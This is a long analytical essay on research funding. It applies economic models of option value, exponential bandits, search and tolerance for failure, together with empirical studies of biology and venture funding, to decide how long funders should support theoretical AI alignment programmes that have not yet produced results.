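The evidence for Steinhardt's method is mostly his own experience. He made little progress for over a year, then adopted the method and completed about one project every four months, though he says other changes also helped. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, offers some broader support for using resources to learn. In its simulations, the labs would have produced substantially fewer papers and citations if they had not explored. However, a theory team may have no countable outputs like these for years.

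A team may also have reason to avoid an informative test if a bad result would end its funding, so the funder's right to stop can change what researchers do.

### The cost of rebuilding a team

A separate argument for continuing a programme is that a funder that disbands a team may find it expensive to rebuild. The researchers will have taken other jobs, and their replacements will have to learn which approaches failed and why. This argument doesn't depend on what the programme itself will reveal.

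*Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) studies a similar problem for firms that must pay to enter or leave a market. It describes firms that wait until prices are well above their costs before they invest, and firms that stay in business for long periods while losing money. Both can be sensible when the future is uncertain, because a firm that enters too soon may lose its entry cost if prices fall, and one that leaves too soon may have to pay that cost again if prices recover.

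*'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) gives figures for Dixit's model that translate easily to a research team. Suppose the team costs $0.5 million to assemble and $1 million a year to run, disbanding it is free, the interest rate is 5%, and the value of a year's work fluctuates by about 20% a year with no trend. Without the fluctuations, the funder should assemble the team if a year's work is worth more than $1.025 million and disband it if the work is worth less than $1 million. With them, the funder should wait until a year's work is worth $1.31 million before assembling the team, and should disband it only when the value falls below $0.80 million.

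Between those two values, the best policy is to leave things as they are. If a year's work is worth $0.9 million, the funder should keep an existing team but should not create an identical new one. So a funder can reasonably set a lower standard for renewing a grant than for making one, even though this might look like favouritism towards established teams. A programme worth less than the lower value should close, even though restarting it would be expensive.

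The argument requires a real chance that the programme will become more valuable. For a firm, that can happen when prices rise. For a theory programme, another team might prove a missing result, or AI developers might start building the kind of system the theory describes. A funder should be able to name some event like this. If a team costs $1.5 million to rebuild and there is a 20% chance that the funder will want it back within a year, keeping it for the year saves $0.3 million on average. That justifies keeping a team that costs $0.2 million more than its work is worth that year, but not one that costs $0.5 million more. The calculation should also include the researchers' time, since they could be working on something better.

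The funder may also be able to make restarting easier. A clear record of what the team tried would save its successors from relearning some of what it knew, and keeping one or two members in the field might preserve much of the remaining knowledge. Theoretical research has an advantage over laboratory science here because there is no equipment to sell and buy back.

Uncertainty doesn't always favour keeping a project going. Weeds adapted Dixit's model to research that can produce a patentable discovery at any moment, and found that a firm might do best to abandon a project that was still expected to make a profit. With the same basic figures, the firm should stop when the prize is worth 1.06 times the break-even value. A firm that makes its discovery while the market is poor has to sell the patent at a low price, so it may be better to pause the research until the market improves. This seems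 unlikely to apply to alignment theory, because a theorem proved early remains available when it becomes more useful. But it shows that pointing to a programme's option value isn't enough to settle whether to continue it.

Unspent money also has option value. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) studies irreversible projects and finds that investing as soon as the benefits exceed the costs ignores what the investor might gain by waiting. Spending $3 million on a second stage keeps a team together and preserves the option of continuing its work, but the funder can't then give that money to a better programme that appears next year.

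### Discoveries that guide later research

A programme can also be valuable for what it teaches people outside it. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) models this by placing research questions along a line, with similar questions close together. The answers form a random path, so knowing one answer helps people guess the answers to nearby questions, though those guesses are less accurate for more distant questions. Knowledge is valuable because it improves decisions based on those guesses.

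Suppose researchers know the answer to one question and then discover the answer to another some distance away. They can now use both answers to guess the ones in between. Halfway between the two, the variance of the guess (the square of its standard deviation) is half what it was when they knew only the first answer. The immediate benefit of the discovery is greatest at an intermediate distance, because there is little to learn about between questions that are very close, and guesses remain poor between questions that are very far apart.

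Carnehl and Schneider find that a discovery much further from existing knowledge, which they call a moonshot, can still be worth funding. At first it is too disconnected to be much use, but it guides later researchers as they work on the questions in between, and they produce more than they would have without it. This makes up for the initial loss if the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

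A supporter of agent foundations could reasonably argue that a precise theory of how an idealised agent reasons would be a discovery of this kind. It might be far from anything engineers can use today and still show later researchers where to look. Those researchers would need enough time to fill the gap, so the argument is weaker for someone who expects dangerous AI soon. It also isn't clear that alignment questions can be arranged along a line, even roughly. Biologists can measure how similar two proteins are, and proteins with similar sequences usually have similar structures. Nobody has a comparable measure for theories of agency, which makes it hard to tell a moonshot from a question that leads nowhere.

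In the model, the benefit of answering a question doesn't depend on what the answer is, so a proof that the natural abstractions conjecture is false could be as informative as a proof that it is true. But the benefit does depend on researchers finding an answer, and a programme that ends without one hasn't proved the conjecture either true or false.

### Who would act on a failure

Only some negative results are informative, though defenders of struggling programmes often make the claim without that limit. We can value a negative result by asking who would do something different after learning of it.

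In the example with two stages, the second stage of an unpromising programme loses $2 million on average. It also fails 99% of the time. For the second stage to break even, each failure would have to be worth about $2 million to somebody. Suppose there is a 30% chance that another team would otherwise spend $3 million on the same idea, and a 50% chance that this team would read about the failure and be convinced by it. The negative result then saves

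$$0.3\times 0.5\times 3=0.45$$

million dollars on average, less than a quarter of what it would need to save. The figure would be higher if many teams were about to try the idea, but most theoretical alignment programmes belong to one team with its own central idea.

The funder may be the most likely to act on a project's failure, if it also funds other projects that rest on the same premise. But if the project failed because the team ran out of money or its leader lost interest, the other projects are no less likely to succeed than before.

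Steinhardt is sceptical of negative results that come without an explanation. A method with three steps and ten ways to do each has 1,000 versions, so a researcher who tries one and fails has tested 0.1% of them. A researcher who finds out why it failed can rule out hundreds of versions at once. Steinhardt once spent months on approaches that were all failing for the same reason, and later realised that he'd had the evidence after a couple of weeks. He doesn't count losing enthusiasm for an idea, or feeling that it won't work, as ruling it out.

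A funder can judge a claim that a programme is producing useful negative results by asking the team which approaches it has ruled out, what argument rules them out, and who has changed plans as a result. If the team has tried a dozen approaches and can't explain why any of them failed, anyone is unlikely to learn much from another failure.

Someone also has to write the results down, or other researchers may repeat the work. Sempere found that some grantees' work had gone unpublished. Researchers have little reason to spend months describing a failure when they could be looking for their next job, so a funder that wants the information should probably pay for it separately. Having two people spend three months writing up what failed and why would cost between $125,000 and $190,000, at the cost per researcher that Open Philanthropy considered for MIRI. That is a small fraction of the $3 million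 cost of another stage, and it would preserve much of what the researchers had learned and make the programme cheaper to restart if circumstances changed.

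## Calculating how long a programme without results should be funded

Many theory programmes have no intermediate test from which a funder could learn much. At the end of each year, the team has either had a breakthrough or it hasn't. Economists have a standard model of this situation, which a funder can use to calculate a stopping date from its estimates.

### The standard model

In the model, a programme's central idea is either sound or unsound, and an unsound idea never succeeds. The funder starts with a probability *p₀* that the idea is sound. A sound idea has a constant breakthrough rate, *λ*. If *λ* is 0.15 per year, a sound programme that has not yet succeeded has about a 14% chance of success in the coming year, whether that is its first year or its twentieth.

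Every silent year makes it less likely that the idea is sound. Imagine 10,000 programmes, of which 2,000 are sound. After five years, 1,055 of the sound programmes have succeeded. The other 945 look just like the 8,000 unsound ones, so a programme that is still silent has a chance of 945/8,945, or 10.6%, of being sound. In general, the funder's belief after *t* silent years is

$$p(t)=\frac{p_0e^{-\lambda t}}{p_0e^{-\lambda t}+1-p_0}.$$

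Another year costs *c* and has a chance of roughly *p(t)λ* of producing a breakthrough worth *B*. Funding should end when

$$p(t)\,\lambda B=c,$$

which happens at the date

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{\lambda B-c}{c}\right).$$

Suppose a programme costs $0.5 million a year and has a 20% chance of being sound. If it is sound, its breakthrough rate is 0.15 a year, and a breakthrough is worth $50 million. At the start, a year of work is worth about $1.5 million. After five years without results, another year is worth $0.8 million, which still exceeds the cost. After ten, the chance that the programme is sound has fallen to 5.3%, and another year is worth only $0.4 million. The funder should stop when that chance reaches 6.7%, after about 8.4 years.

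In this simplest case, funding the programme this year has no extra option value, even though it keeps open the chance to fund it next year. The only possible good news is the breakthrough itself, which ends the project. A year without one leaves the funder more pessimistic, so if this year isn't worth its cost, no later year will be. (The argument fails where intermediate results can raise the funder's hopes, as in the staged examples.) For the same reason, the interest rate doesn't affect the stopping date, though it does affect whether the programme is worth starting.

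### What a wrong date costs

A hard kill criterion at year three would end 64% of sound programmes, but even the best possible date would end 29% of them. The table shows the results for other dates, ignoring interest.

| Funding ends after | Sound programmes ended too soon | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 64% | $2.2 million |
| 5 years | 47% | $2.9 million |
| 8.4 years | 29% | $3.3 million |
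| 15 years | 11% | $2.3 million |
| 20 years | 5% | $0.9 million |
| 25 years | 2% | −$0.9 million |

Stopping after three years without a result loses about a third of the programme's value, and stopping after 15 loses nearly as much. Between five and ten years, the date makes fairly little difference. A funder with these estimates therefore doesn't need to choose the date precisely, but it needs to stop at some point, because funding a programme for up to 25 years without a result is on average worse than not funding it at all.

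Some searches do succeed after years without results. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) describe how Didier Queloz began a doctorate in 1992, when astronomers had spent a decade looking for planets around other stars and found nothing. He joined the search, and the discovery he made with Michel Mayor won them a share of the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics. As with the Green Revolution, people remember this search because it succeeded. The case also matters to funders because the lack of results had driven away many of Queloz's competitors.

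*B* should include only what the world would lose without the programme. If there is a 60% chance that another team would soon find the same result, a $50 million breakthrough is worth $20 million to the funder, and the stopping date moves from 8.4 years to 1.5 years. Once the other teams have given up, the longer date applies. Most theoretical alignment programmes have few competitors, so this is usually a reason to fund them for longer.

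### Slow ideas

The model only partly supports the argument, common among supporters of theory, that funders should wait longer because theory takes a long time. A lack of results is weaker evidence against a slow idea, but each year of work on it is also worth less. With the other numbers unchanged, the stopping date rises from 4.5 years at a breakthrough rate of 0.6 to 6.6 years at 0.3, peaks at about 8.5 years near 0.13, and then falls. At 0.05, when a sound idea takes 20 years on average, the programme isn't worth starting.

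In practice the funder won't know the rate. Suppose half of all sound ideas have a rate of 0.25 and the other half 0.05, so the average is still 0.15. As years pass without results, the funder comes to suspect that the idea, if sound, is one of the slow ones. After ten years it would still give the idea a 7.9% chance of being sound, compared with 5.3% when the rate was known. Yet it should stop funding earlier, after 6.2 years instead of 8.4, because even if the idea is sound, success is probably a long way off. A funder can therefore reasonably stop funding an idea that it thinks may well be sound.

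A better argument for patience is that a theory may need years of groundwork before success is possible, whereas the model assumes that a breakthrough could come on the first day. If the groundwork takes three years, a lack of results during that time is not evidence about whether the programme will succeed. The stopping date should then be counted from year three, which moves it to 11.4 years, and a kill criterion at year three would end every sound programme. The programme is still worth starting, though the delay reduces its average gain from $3.3 million to $1.8 million. A team that wants this allowance should state beforehand how long the groundwork will take, because otherwise it could claim every year that it needs more time.

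### Where the model comes from

Economists call such models exponential bandits because the time until a breakthrough follows an exponential distribution and the choice resembles a gambler's decision whether to keep playing a slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, derive the stopping rule for an investor and an entrepreneur and note that research foundations face the same problem. They define the cost slightly differently, but the funder still stops when the expected return from another period of work falls to what that work costs.

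They then consider an entrepreneur who controls the money and can spend it on herself or work less hard. Success would end the funding, so she may prefer to delay it and ask for another round. The investor must leave her a large enough share of the prize to make honest work attractive, and as prospects fade, too little is left to repay him. When he can see what she does but can't enforce it in a contract, funding slows to a very low rate and stops when belief falls to twice the level at which stopping would be efficient. In the $50 million example, it would stop at 13.3%, after the programme had used the equivalent of a little over three years of full funding.

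Bergemann and Hege also find that projects are worth more when the investor can't observe how the entrepreneur uses the money. The investor then grows more pessimistic on a fixed schedule, whatever the entrepreneur has actually done, which in effect commits him to a final funding date. A well-informed investor can't make that commitment, because he will always fund another round that looks worthwhile. This is an argument for fixing an end date in advance, even if the investor misjudges nothing. But few alignment theorists are likely to be keeping grant money for themselves, and they don't work for a share of a cash prize. The argument therefore applies to them only to the extent that a team can keep its funding by avoiding the work that would settle the question.

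The claim that waiting has no option value depends on success being a single event. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) studies a method that, if good, keeps producing successes at random intervals. The first success brings a return and also shows that the method works, so the player can keep using it. The player should therefore persist for a while even after the expected immediate return falls below what they could earn elsewhere.

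If a sound alignment programme would go on producing results worth $50 million at the same rate, and the interest rate is 5%, the later results add $140 million to the value of the first. The funder should then continue until belief in the programme falls to 1.8%, after about 17.6 years. The simple formula gives the same answer if *B* is $190 million instead of $50 million. A supporter who expects a theory to open up a field can include that benefit in *B*, but adding option value as well would count it twice.

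Keller and colleagues mainly study what happens when several players can try the same uncertain method and watch each other's results. Each player would prefer that the others run the experiments. In the only equilibrium where all players behave alike, they stop once their belief that the method works falls to the level at which a lone player would stop, although they would gain as a group from continuing longer. Alignment funders are in a similar position, since anyone can read a published theorem. A funder that counts only the benefit to its own grantees will stop sooner than is best for the field.

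### Very large stakes

The stopping date depends heavily on the value of success.

| Value of success | Belief at which to stop | Stopping date |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 16.7% | 1.5 years |
| $50 million | 6.7% | 8.4 years |
| $500 million | 0.67% | 24 years |
| $5 billion | 0.067% | 40 years |
| $1 trillion | 0.00033% | 75 years |

Each tenfold increase in the assumed value of success adds about 15 years. Someone who thinks a theory might help avert a global catastrophe will consider $1 trillion a modest estimate, and can defend a programme that has produced nothing in 70 years. The formula still gives a date to stop funding, but nobody now making the grant will be there to apply it.

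This result comes from a mistake in *c*, not a flaw in the formula. For a funder with limited money, *c* should be the value of what the $0.5 million for another year could achieve elsewhere. If alignment theory could be worth $1 trillion, other work on alignment is presumably worth a great deal too. Suppose a new programme has a 10% chance of being sound and has the same cost, breakthrough rate and prize as the old one. The old programme stops being the better use of the money after 5.4 years, when the probability that it is sound falls to 10%. That date is the same whether the prize is $50 million or $1 trillion, because *B* appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

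Enormous stakes justify a long wait for results only if nothing else is worth funding, or if the stalled programme would be worth far more than its rivals if it succeeded. Supporters can argue for either, but they need to compare programmes rather than just point to how much is at risk.

If dangerous AI has a constant chance of arriving each year, that deadline brings the stopping date forward only when a theory takes time to put into use. If the theory were useful as soon as someone found it, the deadline would act like an interest rate and would not change the stopping date. If turning a theorem into a training method takes five years and dangerous AI has a 15% chance of arriving each year, a result worth $50 million has a 44% chance of being ready in time, and the stopping date drops to 2.3 years. With a 3% annual chance, it is 7.3 years.

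### When the alternative is another idea

Kevin McCardle, Ilia Tsetlin and Robert Winkler (2018) modelled a researcher who can always drop an unresolved project and look for a new one. In *When to Abandon an Unresolved Project*, their summary of the results in INSEAD Knowledge, they report that the best time to give up depends mainly on how fast new projects turn up and how fast successful ones usually finish. It hardly depends on the chance that a project will succeed, provided this is below about 50%.

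This is odd at first, because in the standard model the chance of success matters a lot. If the programme in the example had started at 10% instead of 20%, its stopping date would have been 2.9 years instead of 8.4. A simplified calculation shows where the difference comes from. Let a team cost the same every year, whether it is working on an idea or looking for one, and let it need *s* years to find each new idea. All its ideas have the same chance *p* of being sound. To succeed as often as possible, the team should drop each idea after *T* years, where

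$$e^{\lambda T}-1-\lambda T=\frac{\lambda s}{1-p}.$$

With a breakthrough rate of 0.15 per year and a one-year search, the team should give each idea 3.4 years if 5% of ideas are sound and 3.7 years if 20% are. These durations are close because a lower share of sound ideas makes both the current idea and its replacement less likely to work.

The time needed to find a new idea matters much more. If 20% of ideas are sound, a three-year search raises the recommended funding period from 3.7 years to 6.0, and a ten-year search raises it to 9.8. This helps alignment funders, who are unlikely to know whether a theory has a 5% or a 20% chance of being sound but may know how often promising new ones appear. Refine failed to produce a single radically different agenda, which suggests that such agendas appear slowly and that programmes should get more time. If AI systems start to suggest good research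 ideas quickly, each idea should get less time.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) covers the case where the alternatives are known in advance. A searcher faces closed boxes, each with its own cost, delay and possible contents, and opens them one at a time. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price that depends only on that box. The searcher opens the box with the highest reservation price first, and stops when the best thing found so far is worth more than the reservation price of every box still closed.

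This rule favours trying long shots early. In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper production process and can develop either or both of two technologies. The safe one costs 15 and saves either 55 or 100, with equal chances. The risky one costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. Developed alone, the safe technology is worth 55.5 and the risky one 19.7. But the company should start with the risky one, because that plan is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with the safe one. The company can still develop the safe technology if the risky one fails, and doesn't need to if it works.

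Weitzman's search always ends, because there are finitely many boxes and some may not be worth opening. If testing an approach costs $2 million and success is worth $50 million, only approaches with more than a 4% chance of success are worth testing. A funder who knows of six such approaches will stop after six failures at the latest. But the rule requires each box to be independent of the others, so that opening one reveals nothing about the rest. Weitzman lists this among the model's unrealistic assumptions, along with the searcher's inability to abandon a project halfway.

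### A search that never ends

If one approach's failure does provide evidence about the others, the search may never end. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) begins with the example of malaria. After Alphonse Laveran discovered the malaria parasite in 1880, researchers had to find out whether it passed between people through soil, water or an animal such as the mosquito. Failing to find it in soil was a reason to doubt that the available methods could detect it anywhere. But if they could detect it, and it was in only one of these places, the failure also made the other two more likely.

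In their model, at most one of many approaches solves the problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of 100 approaches works, and each is equally likely to be the one. At first, each approach has a 0.2% chance of working. After 50 have failed, the chance that any solution exists falls to 11.1%, but each remaining approach now has a 0.22% chance because only 50 are left. If success is worth $50 million, the expected value of an attempt rises from $100,000 to about $111,000. An approach that costs $105,000 to examine was therefore not worth trying at the start, but is worth trying after the 50 failures.

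Benkert and Letina assume that approaches range smoothly from cheap to impossibly expensive. A researcher tries every approach that is worth its cost and stops at the one that just breaks even. If none succeeds, each remaining approach becomes slightly more likely to work, so those just past the stopping point become worth examining. If these fail too, the process repeats. A search that is worth starting should never end before a success, and it continues for ever if the problem has no solution. If all the approaches cost the same, however, the researcher would examine every one of them in finite time.

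The search never ends, but it gets smaller over time. Suppose that examining the cheapest hundredth of the approaches costs about $80,000, and that the cost of examining further approaches rises in proportion to 1/(1 − *j*), where *j* is the share already examined. A researcher who each year examines every approach currently worth its cost would spend as follows.

| Year | Share of approaches examined | Spending |
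|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $1.79 million |
| 2 | 3.2% | $327,000 |
| 3 | 0.5% | $54,000 |
| 4 | 0.08% | $8,600 |

Total spending never exceeds $2.18 million, even if the search lasts a thousand years, and more than three-quarters of the approaches are never worth examining. A researcher who planned ahead would do less in the first year and more later, but would stay within the same limit. The result therefore doesn't justify paying a team its full budget indefinitely.

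### The dispute over the alarm clock

McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler observed that searches often last longer than seems optimal, and suggested that researchers set an "alarm clock" to stop on time. Benkert and Letina call this potentially short-sighted. An outsider who sees years of failure may not realise that each failure has made the remaining options more likely to succeed, or that the researcher has already cut back. They think people should look at how the intensity of a search changes, not just at whether it stops or continues.

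The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because they make different assumptions about what the researcher can do after stopping. In McCardle, Tsetlin and Winkler's model, someone who stops can find another project. In Benkert and Letina's, stopping yields nothing, so even a tiny expected gain is a reason to continue. If their researcher had any other worthwhile use of the time, the search would eventually end, since the expected gain from another year keeps falling towards zero. A preset stopping date makes more sense for a scarce theorist with other ideas to pursue than for a problem that someone could return to on an occasional free afternoon.

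### Which model fits alignment theory

A defender of a programme without results would prefer the case in which the search never ends. To argue that it applies, the defender has to show that failures rule out some approaches, that untried ones exist, and that the team's costs can fall as its prospects worsen.

A failure rules out an approach only if it is conclusive, as it is in Benkert and Letina's model, where examining an approach shows for certain whether it works. A counterexample is nearly conclusive, and work on eliciting latent knowledge may sometimes produce one. But two years without a proof or a refutation do not rule out an approach.

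An inconclusive failure of one approach can lower the odds that others will succeed. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who doesn't know which approaches are valid or how hard the problem is. When an approach fails to deliver, it may be invalid, or the problem may be so hard that even valid approaches take a long time. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and 30% of approaches are valid. A valid approach has a breakthrough rate of 0.5 a year if the problem is easy and 0.05 if it is hard. An untried approach then has an average rate of 0.083. After two years without a breakthrough on a different approach, this falls to 0.076, because the problem is now more likely to be hard. In Benkert and Letina's model, the same failure would have raised the untried approach's odds.

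Wu also finds that the researcher should sometimes go back to an approach abandoned earlier. In the example, two years without results reduce the chance that an approach is valid from 30% to 14% if the problem is easy, but only to 28% if it is hard. As other approaches fail too, it becomes more likely that the problem is hard, and the old approach looks better again. So a theorist who returns to an idea from five years ago may have good reason to. But Wu assumes that the problem is worth pursuing and studies how to pursue it. The failures that make the old approach look better also imply that success will be slow, which can be a reason for a funder paying by the year to stop.

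The supply of untried approaches is also doubtful. Benkert and Letina's researcher has the full set from the beginning, and at most one approach can be right. Theory teams mostly invent their next approach after the last one has failed, and it usually keeps the same central idea. If every variant depends on that idea, each failure is evidence against all of them, as with the five failed bets that halved the chance of a sixth. A funder can check whether a team has a supply by asking for a list of untried approaches, with rough costs, before the current one is finished. If the list exists and gets shorter, the never-ending search may be a fair description. If the team replaces every failed item with a new one, its failures aren't narrowing the search.

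A team's fixed cost is the hardest difficulty to get around. Benkert and Letina's researcher pays only for the approaches examined, so a year in which few are examined costs almost nothing. In the second year of the spending example, the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the approaches by only about $7,000. If the team also has to pay for an office, or a salary that doesn't depend on how much there is to try, and this comes to more than $7,000 a year, it should close after the first year. A smaller fixed cost would only postpone the end, because the gain from a further year eventually falls below any fixed cost.

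For a team of four costing $1 million or more a year, the standard model is usually the better guide, and it gives a date for ending funding. The never-ending search model better fits a problem that one theorist keeps thinking about for a few weeks a year while working on something else, which is about as close as real research gets to a vanishing search intensity. That model supports a taper over a sudden end only if the work can continue at that scale. A programme that needs four people in regular conversation to make any progress can't continue the same search after shrinking by nine-tenths.

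## Choosing between tolerance of early failure and readiness to terminate

The standard model takes a programme's breakthrough rate as given when calculating stopping dates. In practice, the rate depends partly on what the team chooses to work on, and a team that expects to lose its funding after two bad years may choose differently from one promised six years of funding. So a funder also has to decide how much failure tolerance to offer, meaning how firmly to commit to supporting a project through disappointing early results.

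### Why the threat of termination favours safe work

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a researcher who works for two periods and succeeds or fails in each. The researcher can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, try a new method whose chance is unknown, or do no real work. The funder sees only the results.

Say the conventional method succeeds half the time. The new one is equally likely to be good, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time, or useless. Using the conventional method twice produces one success on average. A researcher could instead try the new method first, stay with it if it succeeds and otherwise go back to the old one. That produces

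$$0.4+0.4\times 0.8+0.6\times 0.5=1.02$$

successes. The new method is more likely to fail at first, but what the researcher learns from it just makes up for that. Over ten periods the advantage grows to 5.98 successes against 5.

If the funder now dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, trying the new method produces an average of 0.72 successes over the two periods, and the conventional method produces 0.75. A researcher who wants as many successes as possible should therefore use the conventional method. One who mainly wants to keep the job has a stronger reason to use it, because it gives a 50% chance of surviving the first review, compared with 40% for the new method.

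Manso's best contract for exploratory work pays for lasting success but not for an early success alone, since the conventional method is more likely to produce an early success. In the example, a researcher who tries the new method has a 32% chance of two successes in a row, compared with 25% for one who uses the conventional method, so two successes are some evidence that the researcher explored.

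Sometimes the funder should even pay for an early failure. If the new method had only a 30% chance of being good, someone trying it would fail in the first period 76% of the time, compared with 50% for someone playing safe. Two successes would be less likely for the researcher exploring the new method (19%) than for the one playing safe (25%), so an early failure would be better evidence of exploration than two successes. But paying for failure gives people a reason to do nothing, so Manso's funder must also reward later success, and never pays for failure in the second period.

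The threat of termination therefore discourages both idleness and exploration. Manso finds that if idleness is the main danger, the funder should dismiss more people than their prospects alone would justify. If the main danger is that people will choose safe work over exploration, the funder should commit to keeping some people it would later prefer to dismiss. It also needs to make long-term commitments, because motivating exploration through a series of one-period contracts always costs more and is impossible under some conditions.

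Low-risk work is probably a greater danger than shirking among alignment theorists, most of whom chose the subject because they care about it. In Wentworth's story about the streetlight, Bob works hard throughout, but on the wrong problem. This favours tolerating early failure, and it makes one-year renewals look like a poor way to fund theory.

However, Manso's contract is hard to copy in full. Any funder can promise to overlook early failure, but rewarding late success requires someone to recognise it, and the value of an alignment theory may stay unclear for a decade. A funder who tolerates failure without rewarding success pays the same whether or not the team works on the hard problem. Manso also wants funders to give prompt feedback when they can judge the results better than the researchers can, but in alignment theory the team usually knows more than the funder.

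The basic idea has some experimental support. In a laboratory experiment, people whose pay tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success explored more than people on fixed wages or ordinary performance pay, and were more likely to discover a new business strategy. The threat of termination could weaken these incentives.

Researchers also have to believe the promise to tolerate early failure. Manso describes how Bank of America set aside 25 branches for testing new products and gave the team a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of its experiments failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were still trying to win the bank's acceptance and feared that too many failures would prevent it. Executives considered raising the target to 40%. A theory team that depends on one foundation might react the same way, whatever its grant letter promises.

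### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence for tolerating early failure in research comes from American biology. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large non-profit, with similar scientists who relied on the NIH. The institute typically appoints scientists for five years and renews them at least once. It lets them change direction freely, and if it ends an appointment, it keeps paying for two more years. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure.

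Azoulay and his co-authors studied 73 investigators the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of people who had narrowly missed appointment, so they drew their comparison group from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the investigators in characteristics such as field, funding and record of highly cited papers, then compared how much each group's output changed.

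| Papers published | Estimated effect of appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Top 5% by citations for their year | 55% more |
| Top 1% by citations for their year | 97% more |

The two groups' output was much the same for the first three years after the appointments and diverged only after four or five. A funder who compared them at year three would have concluded that the extra freedom had no effect.

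Investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Azoulay and colleagues consider this hard to explain if the institute merely picked better scientists, who should have fewer failures. But anyone who publishes 39% more papers of unchanged quality will also have about 39% more flops. The two estimates come from different calculations, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think the average paper became riskier.

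Changes in subject are better evidence that the investigators explored. The investigators worked on newer topics than the prizewinners, and the keywords on their papers overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier work. A wider range of journals cited them. When they applied for NIH grants, reviewers gave them worse scores, perhaps because their ideas were less conventional, though they may also have put less effort into applications they didn't need.

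Selection could still explain part of the result. The institute's panels may be good at spotting people who are about to do something new, and adjusting for past publications would not remove that advantage. Ambitious students may also seek out the investigators' laboratories. Money matters too, since the investigators had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers. Nintil, a blog that covers research funding, calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that a scheme for a narrow elite could expand. It seems believable that better terms increased the number of top papers, but not that they nearly doubled it on their own.

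The institute was also less tolerant than its reputation suggests. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second, so about 39% of investigators would lose their appointment by the end of two terms. Recent achievements had little effect on the first decision but clearly affected the second. This is close to what Manso recommends, which is leniency early on and stricter judgement later.

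An alignment funder could copy the lenient first review more easily than the demanding second one. The investigators published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, and each chose the best five for the reviewers, whereas a theory team might have two papers and some forum posts. The biologists also kept their university posts and could apply to the NIH if the institute dropped them.

A scientist can sometimes explore without a tolerant funder. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to support three projects, and its reviewers advised him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway. By 1984 he had strong evidence that it worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the resulting work. By his own account, failure would have ended his funding. He had an advantage over most theorists because an experiment could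 show within four years that he was right.

### Venture investors who keep paying

Venture capital provides a second test of tolerance. Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, measured how willing venture investors were to keep funding companies that were doing badly. Among companies that had gone public with these investors' backing, those with more tolerant investors were significantly more innovative, and tolerance mattered most for companies at high risk of failure.

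Tian and Wang tested whether tolerant investors attract more innovative founders and concluded that this didn't drive their results. But every company in the main comparison survived long enough to go public, which leaves a different selection problem. If a tolerant investor supported ten hopeless companies for years and one excellent one, only the excellent one would appear in the comparison. The study can therefore show that tolerance is associated with innovation among survivors, but not that tolerance was worth what the investors spent on the rest.

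Its findings about the investors may be more useful to an alignment funder. Capital shortages and career concerns made some venture firms less tolerant of failure than they should have been, and inexperienced firms were more exposed to both pressures. A new foundation that has to impress its donors within three years could end programmes early for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

### The price of tolerance

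The Howard Hughes and venture capital comparisons both concern how tolerance affects people who already have funding. *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) examines how it affects the choice of whom to fund. The paper concludes that tolerant investors tend to choose less radical projects, because a promise not to stop funding costs them more when the early results could be very bad.

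The model has two stages, and if the first fails, the second is expected to lose money. An uncommitted investor then stops, but a committed one continues because it would lose more by damaging its reputation for loyalty to founders. Founders prefer the committed investor, since losing their funding halfway is painful and may hurt their careers. In return, the committed investor asks for a larger share of the company to cover the bad second stages it will have to finance.

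Suppose the first stage costs $0.5 million and succeeds 20% of the time, the second costs $3 million, and losing funding halfway costs the founder the equivalent of $1 million. A steady project is worth $8 million after a successful first stage and $2.5 million after a failed one. A radical project is worth $16 million after a success and nothing after a failure. The total gain to investor and founder, ignoring interest and the founder's other job offers, is as follows.

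| | Investor who always continues | Investor who stops after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Steady project | Gain of $0.1 million | Loss of $0.3 million |
| Radical project | Loss of $0.3 million | Gain of $1.3 million |

Each project can find money from only one kind of investor. The founder of the radical project might much prefer a loyal backer, but the project can't produce enough to pay for that loyalty. In general, stopping after a failed first stage is better when

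$$Y-B>d,$$

where *Y* is the cost of the second stage, *B* is what the project is worth after the failure, and *d* is the cost to the founder of losing the funding. For the steady project, *Y* − *B* is $0.5 million, which is less than *d*. For the radical one it is $3 million.

This result is compatible with the evidence for tolerance. An investor that tolerates early failure may get more adventurous work from the people it backs, but choose less adventurous people to begin with. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf expect a venture firm that never removes founders to prefer founders with a record of success. They expect a doctoral programme that fails many students after their first exams to admit more unconventional students. The Howard Hughes institute fits this pattern, since it was tolerant of scientists after appointing them, but the number of highly cited papers they had already produced strongly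 predicted who was appointed.

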